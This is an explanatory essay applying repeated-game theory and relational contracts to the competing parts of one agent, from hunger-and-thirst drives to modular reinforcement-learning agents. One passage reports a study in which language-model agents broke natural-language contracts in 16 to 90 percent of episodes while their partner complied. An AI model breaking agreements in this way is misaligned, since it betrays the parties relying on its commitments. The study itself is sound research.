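# Relational contracts among the parts of one agent: how repeated interaction enforces deals without a court

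## Agents made of parts, and deals that nobody enforces

A relational contract is an agreement that the parties keep because they value their future relationship more than what they could gain by breaking the agreement. No court or other third party enforces it. *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* (Watson, 2021) traces the term to legal scholars who noticed how much of a long-term business relationship the parties enforce themselves. Economists later formalized the idea using the theory of repeated games and applied it mostly to firms, suppliers and workers.

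The same mathematics may apply inside a single agent. A composite agent is one whose behaviour results from several parts with different aims, such as a person who wants both to sleep and to finish a film, or a robot that may have to choose between its errand and its charging station. A part counts as a subagent when it is modelled as a player with its own preferences in a game. If subagents strike deals, nothing outside the agent enforces them. Which deals can last, what breaks them, and does an agent held together by such deals behave as if it had a single set of goals?

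### Why divide an agent at all

The oldest reason to think of one agent as made of parts is that people feel divided. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, reason is a charioteer with one disciplined horse and one impulsive one. *The modular mind and psychiatry* traces this picture through Freud's ego, superego and id to present-day therapists who speak of semi-independent subpersonalities. Philosophers have a narrower reason, which is to explain how people can act against their own judgment. Someone who judges it best to stop drinking but pours another glass seems both to hold that judgment and to reject it. *Collaborative Irrationality, Akrasia, and Groupthink* reports that many philosophers have tried to escape this paradox by positing several centres of rationality within one person. The article also notes a problem with this approach. If the conflicting reasons belong to two agents, it is hard to see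 why the conflict is any more irrational than a quarrel between neighbours.

Machine learning supplies a practical reason to build an agent from parts. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared two simulated agents on a grid where four resources lay in different places. Each agent had to keep four internal levels, comparable to blood sugar or hydration, near a set point as they fell a little at every step. One agent learned from a single reward that combined all four levels. The other had four learning modules, each with a reward based on one level only. A simple rule added up the values that the modules assigned to each possible move and picked the move with the highest total.

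Both designs had the same number of trainable parameters, yet the single-reward agent improved with a longer initial phase of random moves, while the modular agent did as well or better with almost none. The researchers attribute this to modules learning about places they would not have chosen, which they reach when they lose the contest for control of the body. Halfway through a 30,000-step run, the researchers also fixed one internal level at a value neither agent had encountered before. The single-reward agent could no longer keep the other three levels steady and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them steady. A follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reported that modular agents also coped well as the number of conflicting needs grew.

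These are toy worlds, and the modules in them never bargain, because the adding rule resolves every conflict between them. The results give a designer a reason to build composite agents, but they don't show whether the modules could keep a deal without the adding rule.

Natural selection might favour conflicting parts for similar reasons. In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) analysed decision systems mathematically and found that, under natural physiological limits, the best available system can contain "selfish" agents at odds with one another even though the whole serves one purpose. Selection that acts only on whole animals could therefore still produce inner conflict, although such conflict looks wasteful compared with a seamless decision process.

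John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* starts from decision theory instead. Someone might refuse to swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, and also refuse to swap a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. No utility function over toppings describes this person, but nobody can exploit them either. A committee of two would make the same choices if one member cared only about pepperoni, the other cared only about mushrooms, and every change needed both votes. Wentworth claims more generally that such a committee can represent any preferences that do not run in a circle. This claim is about choices, and a system could make those choices without containing any members. It also assumes that each member's veto holds, and the harder case is a part that can act without the others' consent.

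### Four readings of "part"

Authors divide an agent in different ways. The simulations above deal with drives, such as hunger and thirst, that are active at the same time and compete for control of one body. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes them as sub-agents that compete when the agent selects an action. These drives keep interacting for as long as the body lives, so they are the most natural fit for a theory of repeated dealings.

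Parts can also be one person's selves at different times. *A game theoretic model of intraself cooperation*, by the blogger Hauke, treats a person's morning and evening selves as partners in a repeated trust game. An evening self that overeats leaves the morning self to make up for it with salad and work. A person who always postpones fun for a later self burns out. The psychiatrist George Ainslie developed the best-known theory of this kind. One difficulty for it is that last night's self, unlike a drive, is gone by the time anyone could punish it.

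A third group of authors treats the agent as a large number of specialized modules. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* describes the mind as a collection of subagents with different goals and "no straightforward hierarchy". It then has to explain how the mind can be coherent, since many ways of combining several agents' preferences produce no consistent ordering. Some economists do assume a hierarchy. In *Resource Allocation in the Brain*, Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo (2011) model brain systems that each have private information about how much energy their task needs, and a central coordinator that divides a limited supply among them. If the parts cannot bypass the coordinator, it works much like a court, and they have less need for a relational contract.

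Biologists apply the same vocabulary to genes and cells, which have no foresight. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, for example, treats the modules of a living body as sub-agents bound together by shared stress signals.

### A deal with no judge

David Hume gave the problem its classic form in *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature*. One farmer's corn is ripe today and another's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would profit from helping each other harvest. But once the first farmer's corn is in, he has no selfish reason to help the second, and the second farmer knows this, so he doesn't help today. Each works alone, and both lose their crops because they lack what Hume calls "mutual confidence and security".

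In *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes argues that whoever performs first "has no assurance the other will perform after", because words are too weak to restrain ambition and greed. Where no common power can compel performance, he says, any reasonable suspicion makes such an agreement void. Hume thought self-interest could lead people to keep these agreements without any change in their character. In his account, I help you because I expect you to return the favour in the hope of more help later, and anyone who breaks a promise risks never being trusted again.

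The theory of relational contracts is more or less a mathematical version of Hume's answer. Watson distinguishes external enforcement, by courts and other third parties, from self-enforcement, in which the parties' own incentives are enough. He adds that all enforcement is self-enforcement at some level, presumably because judges and police officers also need reasons to act. Economists who study a firm and its supplier can usually take it for granted that courts will do their job, but the parts of one agent may have only self-enforcement to rely on.

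### Two drives, one body

Suppose hunger and thirst share a body. In each period, each drive either yields control whenever the other's need is greater or grabs control regardless. If both yield, the body eats when food matters most and drinks when water matters most, and each drive gets a payoff of 3. If only one grabs, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both grab, the body dithers between eating and drinking, and each drive gets 1. In the table, hunger's payoff comes first.

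| | Thirst yields | Thirst grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunger yields** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Hunger grabs** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs that Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham use in their course slides *Discounted Repeated Games*. If thirst yields, hunger gets 5 by grabbing and 3 by yielding. If thirst grabs, hunger gets 1 by grabbing and 0 by yielding. Grabbing is better for hunger either way, and the same holds for thirst. So if they play only once, both grab and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both yielded.

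Mutual grabbing is the only Nash equilibrium here. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own. If both drives yield, either can gain 2 by switching to grabbing alone. If only one grabs, the other can gain 1 by grabbing too.

Letting one drive go first, as in Hume's story, does not help. If hunger moves first and yields, thirst gets 5 by grabbing and 3 by yielding, so it grabs. Hunger would therefore get 0 by yielding and 1 by grabbing, so it grabs too. Georges points out in *Cooperation in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that a fixed number of rounds does not help either. If both players know which round is the last, both grab in that round regardless of what happened before. Yielding in the round before it therefore cannot earn a later reward, so both grab there too, and the same reasoning applies to every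 earlier round. A future with no known end could change this.

### What the future adds

The players now repeat the game in the table every period, and this repeated game is called the stage game. To compare a gain now with losses later, a player uses a discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that the player puts on the next period relative to this one. It covers both impatience and the chance that the interaction stops. If a player values tomorrow at 90 percent of today, and tomorrow's round has an 80 percent chance of taking place, then δ is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A payoff two periods away gets the weight δ², one three periods away δ³, and so on. The weights 1 + δ + δ² + … add up to 1/(1 − δ) for any δ below 1.

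Suppose both drives follow a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger. Each drive yields from the first period until either one grabs, and then grabs forever after. Would hunger gain by grabbing first?

- Keeping the deal gives 3 in every period: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).
- Breaking it gives 5 now and 1 in every later period: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).
- Keeping is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).
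- Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which is 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ.
- Rearranging gives 4δ ≥ 2, so δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The drives can sustain mutual yielding if δ, the weight of the next period relative to this one, is at least (5 − 3)/4, or 1/2. The numerator is what a drive gains today by grabbing, and the denominator is that gain plus the 2 it then forgoes in each later period. At δ = 0.6, keeping the deal is worth 7.5 and breaking it is worth 6.5. At δ = 0.4, keeping it is worth 5 and breaking it about 5.67, so the deal fails. Delaying the grab doesn't change this comparison, because the future looks the same from every period until someone breaks the deal. When Jackson and colleagues raise the payoff of a lone grab from 5 to 10, the threshold rises to 7/9.

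### Would the punishment really follow?

The calculation relies on a threat, and a threat deters only if the player who made it would carry it out. Game theorists therefore require a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is stricter than a Nash equilibrium. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no player gains by departing from its strategy after any history of play, including histories that the strategies would never produce.

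We need to check grim trigger after two kinds of history. If nobody has grabbed yet, the comparison above applies, and yielding is best when δ is at least 1/2. If somebody has grabbed, both drives grab forever under grim trigger. A drive that yielded then would get 0 instead of 1 for that period and change nothing afterwards, so grabbing is best. Grim trigger is therefore subgame-perfect when δ is at least 1/2.

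Some threats are not credible. Suppose thirst has a third move, freezing the body, which gives each drive a payoff of −10 for the period. Thirst threatens to freeze the body forever if hunger grabs, while hunger plays grim trigger. When δ is at least 1/2, this is a Nash equilibrium in which both drives yield and thirst never has to carry out its threat. But if hunger did grab, thirst would get −10 a period by freezing the body and 1 by grabbing, so it would not carry out the threat, and the equilibrium is not subgame-perfect.

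Grabbing in every period, whatever has happened, is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and this holds for any δ. Repetition therefore makes the deal possible but not certain, and the general theorem on repeated games shows how wide the range of possible outcomes is.

### What the model takes for granted

Treating hunger as a player is a modelling choice, and some reject it outright. *Metacognitive Control of Categorial Neurobehavioral Decision Systems* argues that a person at two different times is still one person, whose motives differ because the rewards and punishments differ. On this view, interests within that person cannot have their own utility functions, and calling them agents is "unnecessarily metaphysical". This seems right as an objection to the claim that hunger is literally a small agent. But a game model needs only the weaker claim that a part's influence on behaviour changes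 with its payoffs roughly as a player's conduct would. This is an empirical claim, and it will be false for some parts.

For it to be true, the part needs stable preferences. The payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and 1 must be worth the same to it next week, or a future loss cannot offset a present gain. There must also be some memory. Grim trigger needs only a yes-or-no record of whether anyone has ever grabbed, but without that record a history with a grab looks the same as one without, and no punishment can begin. The part must also be able to respond to the record. A learning process that shifts behaviour after a breach might be enough; conscious deliberation is not necessary.

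The modules that Dulberg and colleagues built are a useful test because their whole design is known. Each module had its own fixed reward and a discount factor of 0.5 per step. But its input included only the nearby resources and the four internal levels, not which module's preferred action had been chosen before, and the adding rule weighed every module's values in the same way regardless of history. So the modules had preferences and a stake in the future, but they could not play grim trigger.

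## What repetition can sustain: the folk theorem

Mutual yielding is only one of the deals that hunger and thirst could keep. It fails at δ = 0.4, but the drives could take turns instead. Hunger grabs alone in one period and thirst in the next, and if either grabs out of turn, both grab forever. A drive that is due to yield gets 0 now, 5 in the next period, 0 in the one after, and so on, which is worth 5δ/(1 − δ²), or about 2.38. If it grabs instead, it gets 1 now and in every later period, which is worth 1/(1 − δ), or about 1.67. So both drives keep this deal at δ = 0.4, and would at any δ of at least 1/4.

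The folk theorem is a general result about which deals patient players can sustain. It got its name because game theorists knew it for years before anyone published it. Its several versions differ mainly in how harshly the players can punish.

### Feasible payoffs and the minmax

A player's average payoff is its discounted total multiplied by 1 − δ, so a steady 3 per period has an average of 3. A combination of average payoffs is feasible if the players can produce it by alternating between outcomes of the stage game or by choosing among them with a random signal that everyone sees. For the two drives, the feasible combinations fill a four-sided area whose corners are the entries in the table: (3, 3), (5, 0), (0, 5) and (1, 1), with hunger's payoff first.

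A player's minmax is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it gives its best reply to whatever they do. Hunger's best reply earns 5 if thirst yields, 1 if thirst grabs, and something in between if thirst randomizes. Hunger's minmax is therefore 1, and so is thirst's. No equilibrium can give a player less than its minmax on average, because the player could do better by choosing its best reply in every period.

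This leaves the feasible combinations in which each drive gets more than 1. They include (3, 3) and some very lopsided deals. If the drives yield together in a third of the periods and hunger grabs alone in the rest, hunger averages 4⅓ and thirst averages 1. A similar deal that gives thirst slightly more than 1 qualifies.

### Two versions of the theorem

James Friedman published the simpler version in 1971. If a feasible combination of payoffs gives every player strictly more than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game does, then for δ close enough to 1, some subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game has those average payoffs. The proof generalizes grim trigger. The players follow the deal until someone departs from it, then play the stage-game equilibrium forever.

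*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) reduced the lower bound on the payoffs that repetition can sustain from the stage-game equilibrium to the minmax. With two players, any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player strictly more than its minmax is the average payoff of some subgame-perfect equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1. With three or more players, the result needs an extra condition.

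For the two drives, both versions cover the same deals, because mutual grabbing already holds each drive to its minmax of 1. The versions differ if thirst can also freeze the body, which gives each drive a payoff of −10 for the period. Hunger's minmax then drops to −10, while thirst's stays at 1. The second version then covers an arrangement in which thirst always grabs and hunger always yields, with payoffs of 0 for hunger and 5 for thirst. Hunger would be better off with no arrangement, since it gets 1 per period when both drives grab.

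### Why the punishers punish

Thirst can credibly threaten to freeze the body briefly if something good for thirst follows, but not to freeze it forever. Suppose that after any departure from the arrangement, thirst freezes the body for one period while hunger grabs, and then both return to the arrangement. If either departs from this plan during the freeze, the freeze starts again.

- Before any breach, hunger gets 0 per period by yielding. If it grabs once, it gets 1 now and −10 in the next period, so grabbing does not pay when δ is at least 1/10.
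- During the freeze, hunger gets −10 whatever it does, and departing would only bring another freeze.
- Before any breach, thirst already gets 5, the highest payoff in the game.
- During the freeze, thirst gets −10 now and 5 next period if it carries out the punishment. If it grabs instead, it gets 1 now and −10 next period. It therefore carries out the punishment when −10 + 5δ ≥ 1 − 10δ, which means δ ≥ 11/15.

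So when δ is at least 11/15, thirst can keep hunger at 0 indefinitely with a threat that it really would carry out.

Fudenberg and Maskin's proof for two players works in the same way. After a departure, each player holds the other to its minmax for a fixed number of periods, and then they return to the deal. Any departure during the punishment restarts it. The punishment has to last long enough to cancel the gain from cheating, but end soon enough that going through it and returning to the deal is better than getting the minmax forever.

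Earlier proofs, for players who do not discount the future, used a chain of threats. Anyone who refused to punish would face a longer punishment, anyone who refused to impose that one would face a longer one still, and so on. Fudenberg and Maskin show that this chain can fail when players discount the future. In their example, a punisher loses 2 per period while holding the other player to 0. Each punishment must then be harsher than the last, but each added period adds less to the punishment because distant periods count for little.

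With three or more players, it may be impossible for all of them to minmax one another at once, so the proof adds a reward for punishing. When one player cheats, the others hold it to its minmax payoff for a while, and afterwards everyone except the cheater gets a small permanent bonus. A punisher who shirks becomes the next target and loses the bonus.

If punishing someone requires random moves, the punisher could pick whichever move it prefers and pretend the choice was random, because the other players see only the moves. Adjusting later rewards so that the punisher is indifferent between the moves solves this problem. The adjustment takes much more bookkeeping than grim trigger, and simple drives may not be capable of it.

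### The worst credible punishment

In work published in 1988, Dilip Abreu showed that a simple rule can sustain any outcome that some subgame-perfect equilibrium can sustain. Whenever a player departs, play switches to the subgame-perfect equilibrium that is worst for that player, whatever happened before. So one only needs to find each player's worst equilibrium, not search through every possible scheme of punishment.

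To see why, we can take any equilibrium and replace the punishment for each departure with the worst equilibrium for the player who departed. The new punishment is credible because it is an equilibrium. It also gives that player no more than the old punishment did, so a player who had no reason to depart before still has none.

Without the freeze, mutual grabbing gives each of the two drives 1, and no equilibrium can give either less, so grim trigger is already the harshest credible punishment. Permanent mutual yielding therefore requires δ to be at least 1/2, whatever the punishment. Below that threshold, the drives have to settle for other deals, such as taking turns.

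Requiring threats to be credible barely reduces the payoffs that very patient players can sustain. In *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1990) gave conditions under which credible threats support exactly the same payoffs as threats that nobody would carry out, provided the discount factor δ is above some threshold less than 1.

### Parts that want the same thing

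The extra condition for three or more players matters for composite agents, whose parts may share goals. Suppose three modules each choose left or right, and every module gets 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two can hold the third to 0 by choosing different sides, so each module's minmax payoff is 0. Yet Fudenberg and Maskin prove that no subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game has an average payoff below 1/4, however patient the modules are.

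To prove this, suppose each module chooses left with some probability. At least two of the three probabilities must lie on the same side of one half. The third module can choose the side those two favour, and all three then match with probability at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Now let w be the lowest average payoff in any equilibrium. In the first period of that equilibrium, some module could get at least 1/4 by deviating, and its average payoff afterwards would be at least w. So w must be at least (1 − δ)/4 + δw, which means w is at least 1/4.

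Fudenberg and Maskin ruled out such cases by requiring full dimensionality, which means that the set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. Roughly, it must be possible to raise or lower each player's payoff independently of the others. In *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994) showed that a weaker condition is enough, namely that no two players have equivalent preferences. Two players have equivalent preferences if one's payoff always equals a constant plus a positive multiple of the other's, so that they rank all gambles in the same way.

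This matters in their proof because, after the players punish someone, they move to a lasting phase designed for that player, and each player must do worse in its own phase than in anyone else's. That is impossible if two players rank everything alike, because the first would have to prefer the second's phase and the second would have to prefer the first's. Abreu and colleagues also show that the condition is necessary in games where no two players can be pushed down to their lowest attainable payoffs at the same time.

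Suppose a third subagent, which tracks blood sugar, joins hunger and thirst, and its payoffs rise and fall exactly with hunger's. If it breaks a deal, thirst cannot punish it without also punishing hunger, so hunger has no reason to help. A designer who copies a module to improve enforcement therefore gains no independent punisher.

But shared preferences also rule out some bad outcomes. Abreu and colleagues describe a result by Quan Wen that replaces the minmax with a higher floor, the "effective minmax", because any player with equivalent preferences might spoil the punishment. In the matching game, this raises the floor from 0 to 1/4. The modules can no longer threaten each other with payoffs below 1/4, but they can't get stuck there either.

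### Possible is not the same as likely

The folk theorem shows that patient players can cooperate, but it gives no reason to expect that they will. Mutual grabbing in every period remains an equilibrium at any δ, and the drives could also settle on a deal that is barely better. Suppose they grab together in 99 periods out of every 100 and yield together in the other one, and any grab in a yielding period ends the yielding forever. A drive that grabs in a yielding period gains 2 then but loses 2 in every hundredth period afterwards. Keeping the deal is worthwhile if δ¹⁰⁰ is at least 1/2, so δ must be about 0.993 or more. Each drive then averages about 1.02 per period, compared with 3 if both always yielded. Only very patient drives can sustain this poor deal, so patience widens the range of bad deals as well as good ones.

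This makes the theory hard to test. As Rasmusen (1992) points out, subgame perfection rules out almost nothing that an observer might see over a finite stretch of play. Someone who watched two drives fight for a thousand periods could not conclude that they were impatient. A person who never trusts their own resolutions, and so never makes any, may also be in a stable equilibrium.

Something else has to select among the equilibria. One candidate is a focal point, Thomas Schelling's term for an outcome that stands out enough that each player expects the others to aim for it. Equal treatment stands out in a symmetric game, but there may be no common standard for equal treatment between hunger and thirst.

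Economists often assume that the parties negotiate. In Watson's basic model, they choose the arrangement with the highest joint value and divide the gain over disagreement according to fixed bargaining weights. If disagreement means mutual grabbing, the two drives have a joint gain of 6 − 2 = 4, and equal weights give each of them 1 + 2 = 3. If hunger had three times the weight of thirst, the formula would give hunger 4 and thirst 2. Watson's parties could reach that split by paying each other money, but the drives cannot reach it by mixing their moves, because thirst can get at most 1.5 when hunger gets 4.

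Parts that can't negotiate may still learn, but learning can lead them to an inefficient equilibrium. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, note that this happens when reinforcement learners gradually adjust their strategies to raise their own payoffs. A likely reason is that grabbing raises a part's payoff immediately, while yielding raises it only if the partner has already learned to respond to it.

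The remaining option is design, in which the engineer who builds the modules gives them the strategies of a good equilibrium. The engineer can then use the theorem to check whether the modules would keep following those strategies if each began to pursue its own payoff.

### What one part can enforce alone

A designer might need to program only one of the parts. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that let one player fix a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. For example, hunger could ensure that its average payoff exceeds 1 by twice as much as thirst's does. Thirst could change how far both payoffs exceed 1, but not the ratio.

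Dimou and McAvoy worked out exactly which relations a player can enforce when the future is discounted. They proved that any enforceable relation can be enforced without a long memory, by a strategy that uses only the opponent's last move and the probabilities with which the player chose its own last move. They also give a formula for the smallest sufficient δ. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a ratio χ greater than 1, it is (2χ + 3)/(4χ + 1).

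For a ratio of 2, hunger therefore needs δ to be at least 7/9. Thirst's best reply is to yield in every period, which gives thirst 2.25 and hunger 3.5. If thirst always grabs, both get 1. The same δ allows a generous version, in which hunger's shortfall below 3 is always twice thirst's. Equal payoffs correspond to a ratio of 1, for which the formula gives δ = 1. Tit-for-tat, which starts by yielding and then copies the other player's last move, can therefore guarantee equality only without discounting.

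These strategies need neither an agreement nor a partner's cooperation in enforcing one, so they might suit simple parts. But the result assumes that hunger sticks to its strategy, even though it might sometimes do better by abandoning it. A module with a fixed program can do this, but a drive that keeps adjusting to its payoffs may not be able to.

### Contracts between AI agents

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to AI agents that write contracts in ordinary language. In its theorem, two agents agree on a contract and then carry it out in infinitely many episodes. Each agent gains by violating the contract while the other complies, but both prefer mutual compliance to mutual violation. If δ is high enough, a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists in which both always comply. The proof uses grim trigger, and each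 agent's threshold for δ comes from the same formula that gave 1/2 for the two drives.

The theorem assumes, mostly for convenience, that both agents have the same discount factor. The proof treats each agent separately and would also work if each had its own δ above its own threshold. A much more important assumption is that after every episode, both agents learn with certainty whether either of them violated the contract. Contracts in ordinary language often leave this open to dispute. For their experiments, Sajja and colleagues told the agents to state every price, quantity and payment explicitly, and a separate language model translated the results into formal terms.

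Each contract in the experiments ended after eleven weeks, so the experiments do not test the theorem. A customer made payments in six of those weeks and a supplier delivered goods in the other five. Language-model agents broke the contract in 16 to 90 percent of episodes when their partner kept its side. Directly telling the agents not to break it, or describing institutional incentives in the prompt, cut this to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, but the agents also earned considerably less.

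## Relational contracts: how large a promise the future can back

The folk theorem covers players who are patient enough, but it leaves open how much two parties can promise each other when their patience is limited. Economists who study firms and workers have a precise answer, which relies on payments, such as bonuses, that one side could legally withhold. Applying it to hunger and thirst would require something they could transfer to each other. It also matters what happens to them when a deal collapses and neither can leave.

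### From handshakes to a theory

The idea began with fieldwork by Macaulay (1963), whose *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* reported interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers, nearly all from companies with plants in Wisconsin or from law firms. All ten purchasing agents he asked about cancellations expected to be able to cancel an order and pay only for the seller's major expenses, such as scrapped steel, although the law also entitled the seller to its lost profit. A packaging manufacturer audited its records and found that 75 percent of its sampled orders from 1953 had no agreed terms or no binding contract. The firms mostly kept their word anyway, because they wanted repeat orders and a good reputation. Macaulay called his findings tentative, and his sample was not random.

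Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, reduced this behaviour to the rule that a party stops cooperating if and only if it gains more by stopping now than it expects to gain by continuing. Bull (1987) analysed bonuses that an employer pays only because it wants the relationship to continue. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) modelled employment as a repeated game and worked out every sequence of wages and performance that a firm and an employee can sustain. They found that what can be sustained depends on the total future gain, not on how the two sides divide it.

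In these models, the contract is a subgame-perfect equilibrium that specifies what each party does and pays after every possible history. Real agreements are vaguer. MacLeod and Malcomson (2023) concede in *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment* that Macaulay's firms often relied on their relationships instead of planning, whereas nothing unforeseen can happen in the models.

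### Levin's model

The standard version comes from Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*. An employer and a worker have the same discount factor δ and care only about expected amounts of money, not about risk. Each period runs as follows:

1. The employer offers a fixed salary and a bonus that will depend on the result.
2. The worker accepts or declines. If the worker declines, both get their fallback payoffs for that period.
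3. The worker chooses how much effort to make. Effort is costly to the worker but makes good results more likely.
4. Both see the result, though the employer may not see the effort.
5. The employer pays the salary, which a court would enforce, and decides whether to pay the bonus. A negative bonus is a fine, which the worker can refuse to pay.

If either refuses a promised payment, cooperation ends and both get their fallback payoffs from then on.

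The surplus is the value of the result minus the cost of effort. Salaries and bonuses divide it but do not change its size. Let S be the amount per period by which the expected surplus exceeds the two fallback payoffs combined. The employer gets Sₑ of this gain and the worker gets the rest, Sᵥ.

- The employer is most tempted to cheat when it owes the highest bonus. Paying preserves a gain of Sₑ in every later period, worth δSₑ + δ²Sₑ + … = δ/(1 − δ) × Sₑ. So the highest bonus can be no larger than that.
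- The worker is most tempted when the bonus is lowest, which may mean paying a fine. The fine can be no larger than δ/(1 − δ) × Sᵥ.
- Adding the two conditions gives: highest bonus − lowest bonus ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × S.

The self-enforcement constraint says the bonus can vary by at most S × δ/(1 − δ). Suppose S is 10. At δ = 0.5, δ/(1 − δ) is 1, so the limit is 10. At δ = 0.8, it is 4, so the limit is 40.

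The constraint depends only on the total S because the fixed salary can shift the gain to whichever side has to keep the larger promise. At δ = 0.5, an employer that gets the whole gain of 10 can promise a bonus of 10. If the two sides split the gain equally, the employer can promise a bonus of 5 and the worker a fine of 5, so the worker's best and worst outcomes still differ by 10.

### How much effort a bonus can buy

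Suppose both sides can see the effort. It costs the worker 15 and is worth 30 to the employer, and the fallback payoffs add up to 5, so S is again 10. The bonus has to be at least 15, or the worker would do better by shirking. A limit of 40 allows a bonus that large, but a limit of 10 does not.

At δ = 0.5, the two could still agree on less effort. Effort that costs 8 and is worth 22 gives S = 22 − 8 − 5 = 9, so the limit is 9 and a bonus of 8 is credible. MacLeod and Malcomson show that, in general, once δ is too low to sustain the first-best (the best outcome available with perfect enforcement), the most the parties can sustain declines as δ falls.

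Imperfect checking also reduces the effort a deal can support. Malcomson's (2010) survey, *Relational Incentive Contracts*, shows that if the employer checks the work with probability ρ, the future gain must cover the cost of effort divided by ρ. If the employer checks half the time, a future gain of 10 supports effort that costs at most 5.

The survey also discusses General Motors' 1919 agreement to buy car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years. Fisher later refused to build a plant beside the Buick assembly plant in Flint, and General Motors took the company over. The economist Benjamin Klein argues that the required investment had become too large for the relationship to support, but other economists dispute his reading.

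### Why the best contracts are simple

A relational contract could change its terms after every result. Levin showed that the parties often lose nothing by using a stationary contract, which has the same terms in every period. An employer can reward good work by promising better terms next period, or it can pay the value of that promise as a bonus now and keep the usual terms. The worker's incentive and the total surplus are the same either way, because the bonus only transfers money from the employer to the worker. This works only if both sides value the means of payment equally. Otherwise, rewards have to come from changes to the terms, which then depend on past results.

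When the employer cannot see effort, the best contract also needs only two levels of pay. Suppose results are poor, fair or good with probabilities of 20, 30 and 50 percent if the worker makes an effort, and 60, 20 and 20 percent otherwise. The bonus can vary by at most 10.

- A graded bonus of 0, 5 or 10 pays 6.5 on average with effort and 3 without, so effort earns an extra 3.5.
- A bonus of 10 for any fair or good result pays 8 with effort and 4 without, so effort earns an extra 4.

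If effort costs 4, only the second scheme works. A fair result is more likely with effort than without it, so it should earn the full bonus. Paying a middle amount for it would leave part of the limited spread unused. Levin's general result requires some conditions on how effort changes the odds.

Levin found that when only the worker knows how costly effort is on a given day, the best contract may require the same inefficient level of effort whatever the cost. Asking for more effort on easy days would require a larger bonus, and the future value of the relationship may be too small to back it.

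The problem is harder when only the employer can judge the result, because the employer could call good work poor and keep the bonus. To keep the employer truthful, reporting poor work must lose it as much as reporting good work. Suppose the bonus is 10 and the rest of the relationship is worth 20 to the employer. If a report of poor work ends the relationship with probability 1/2, the employer loses 10 on average, the same as the bonus, so it has no reason to lie. A fine paid to the employer would not work, because it would reward reports of poor work. This is why Levin's best contracts with subjective evaluation end after poor performance. Even a hard worker sometimes gets a poor result, so some of these relationships end although nobody cheated.

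### What could one drive pay another?

In Levin's model, a payment of money costs the payer exactly what the recipient gains, can be any size, arrives at once, and has the same value whatever else has happened. No obvious currency inside one agent has all four properties.

Time in control of the body is the most natural candidate for compensation between drives. But an hour of control is worth a lot to a drive in need and little to a satisfied one, and the drives also need that time to produce the surplus. If hunger and thirst normally yield, thirst can compensate hunger only by letting it grab alone some of the time, and thirst then loses 1.5 for every 1 that hunger gains.

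In Levin's model with S = 10, δ = 0.5 and an equal split, each side has a future gain of 5 to lose. With money, the recipient could bear a cost of up to 10, because it would protect its own future gain of 5 and receive a bonus of 5. If the same exchange rate held here, a payment of 5 would deliver only 3⅓, so the recipient could bear at most 8⅓. The true limit is lower still, because the payments would also reduce the surplus.

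Attention is another candidate. It comes in small amounts, and a part that is not in control might still want it, for instance to track where food is. But a drive cannot save attention for later, and a drive with nothing to learn gains little from it.

Future favours remove the need for a currency, but a favour is itself a promise. In the example where thirst has the whole future gain of 10, the largest bonus it would deliver at δ = 0.5 is 10. If it can deliver the bonus only at the same point in the next period, hunger values it at 5 today. The parts must also remember how much one owes the other, while grim trigger requires only a yes-or-no record.

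An engineer could bring software modules much closer to Levin's model by giving them a currency, such as points they can spend on control at any time. But some mechanism would have to stop the modules from forging or ignoring the points, and that mechanism would be a small court.

### When no part can leave

When a deal breaks down, a worker can usually find another job and an employer can usually find another worker, but hunger and thirst have to keep sharing one body. Their fallback payoff is therefore what they get there without cooperation, which in the game is 1 each from mutual grabbing.

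A deal is easier to keep when the drives cannot leave. With a fallback of 1 each, their combined surplus over the fallback is 4 per period and the threshold for δ is 1/2. If each drive could leave and get 2 per period elsewhere, the surplus would be only 2 and the threshold would rise to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2) = 2/3.

Economists have found the same effect among people. Bentley MacLeod concluded from his early work that members of successful cooperatives typically lose something if they leave. He and Lorne Carmichael later studied a market in which people meet, talk, play a prisoner's dilemma and may then move on. The most profitable plan in that market is to promise cooperation, cheat and leave, unless something such as an exchange of costly gifts makes each new relationship expensive to start. Two drives in one body can't do this to each other, because neither can leave.

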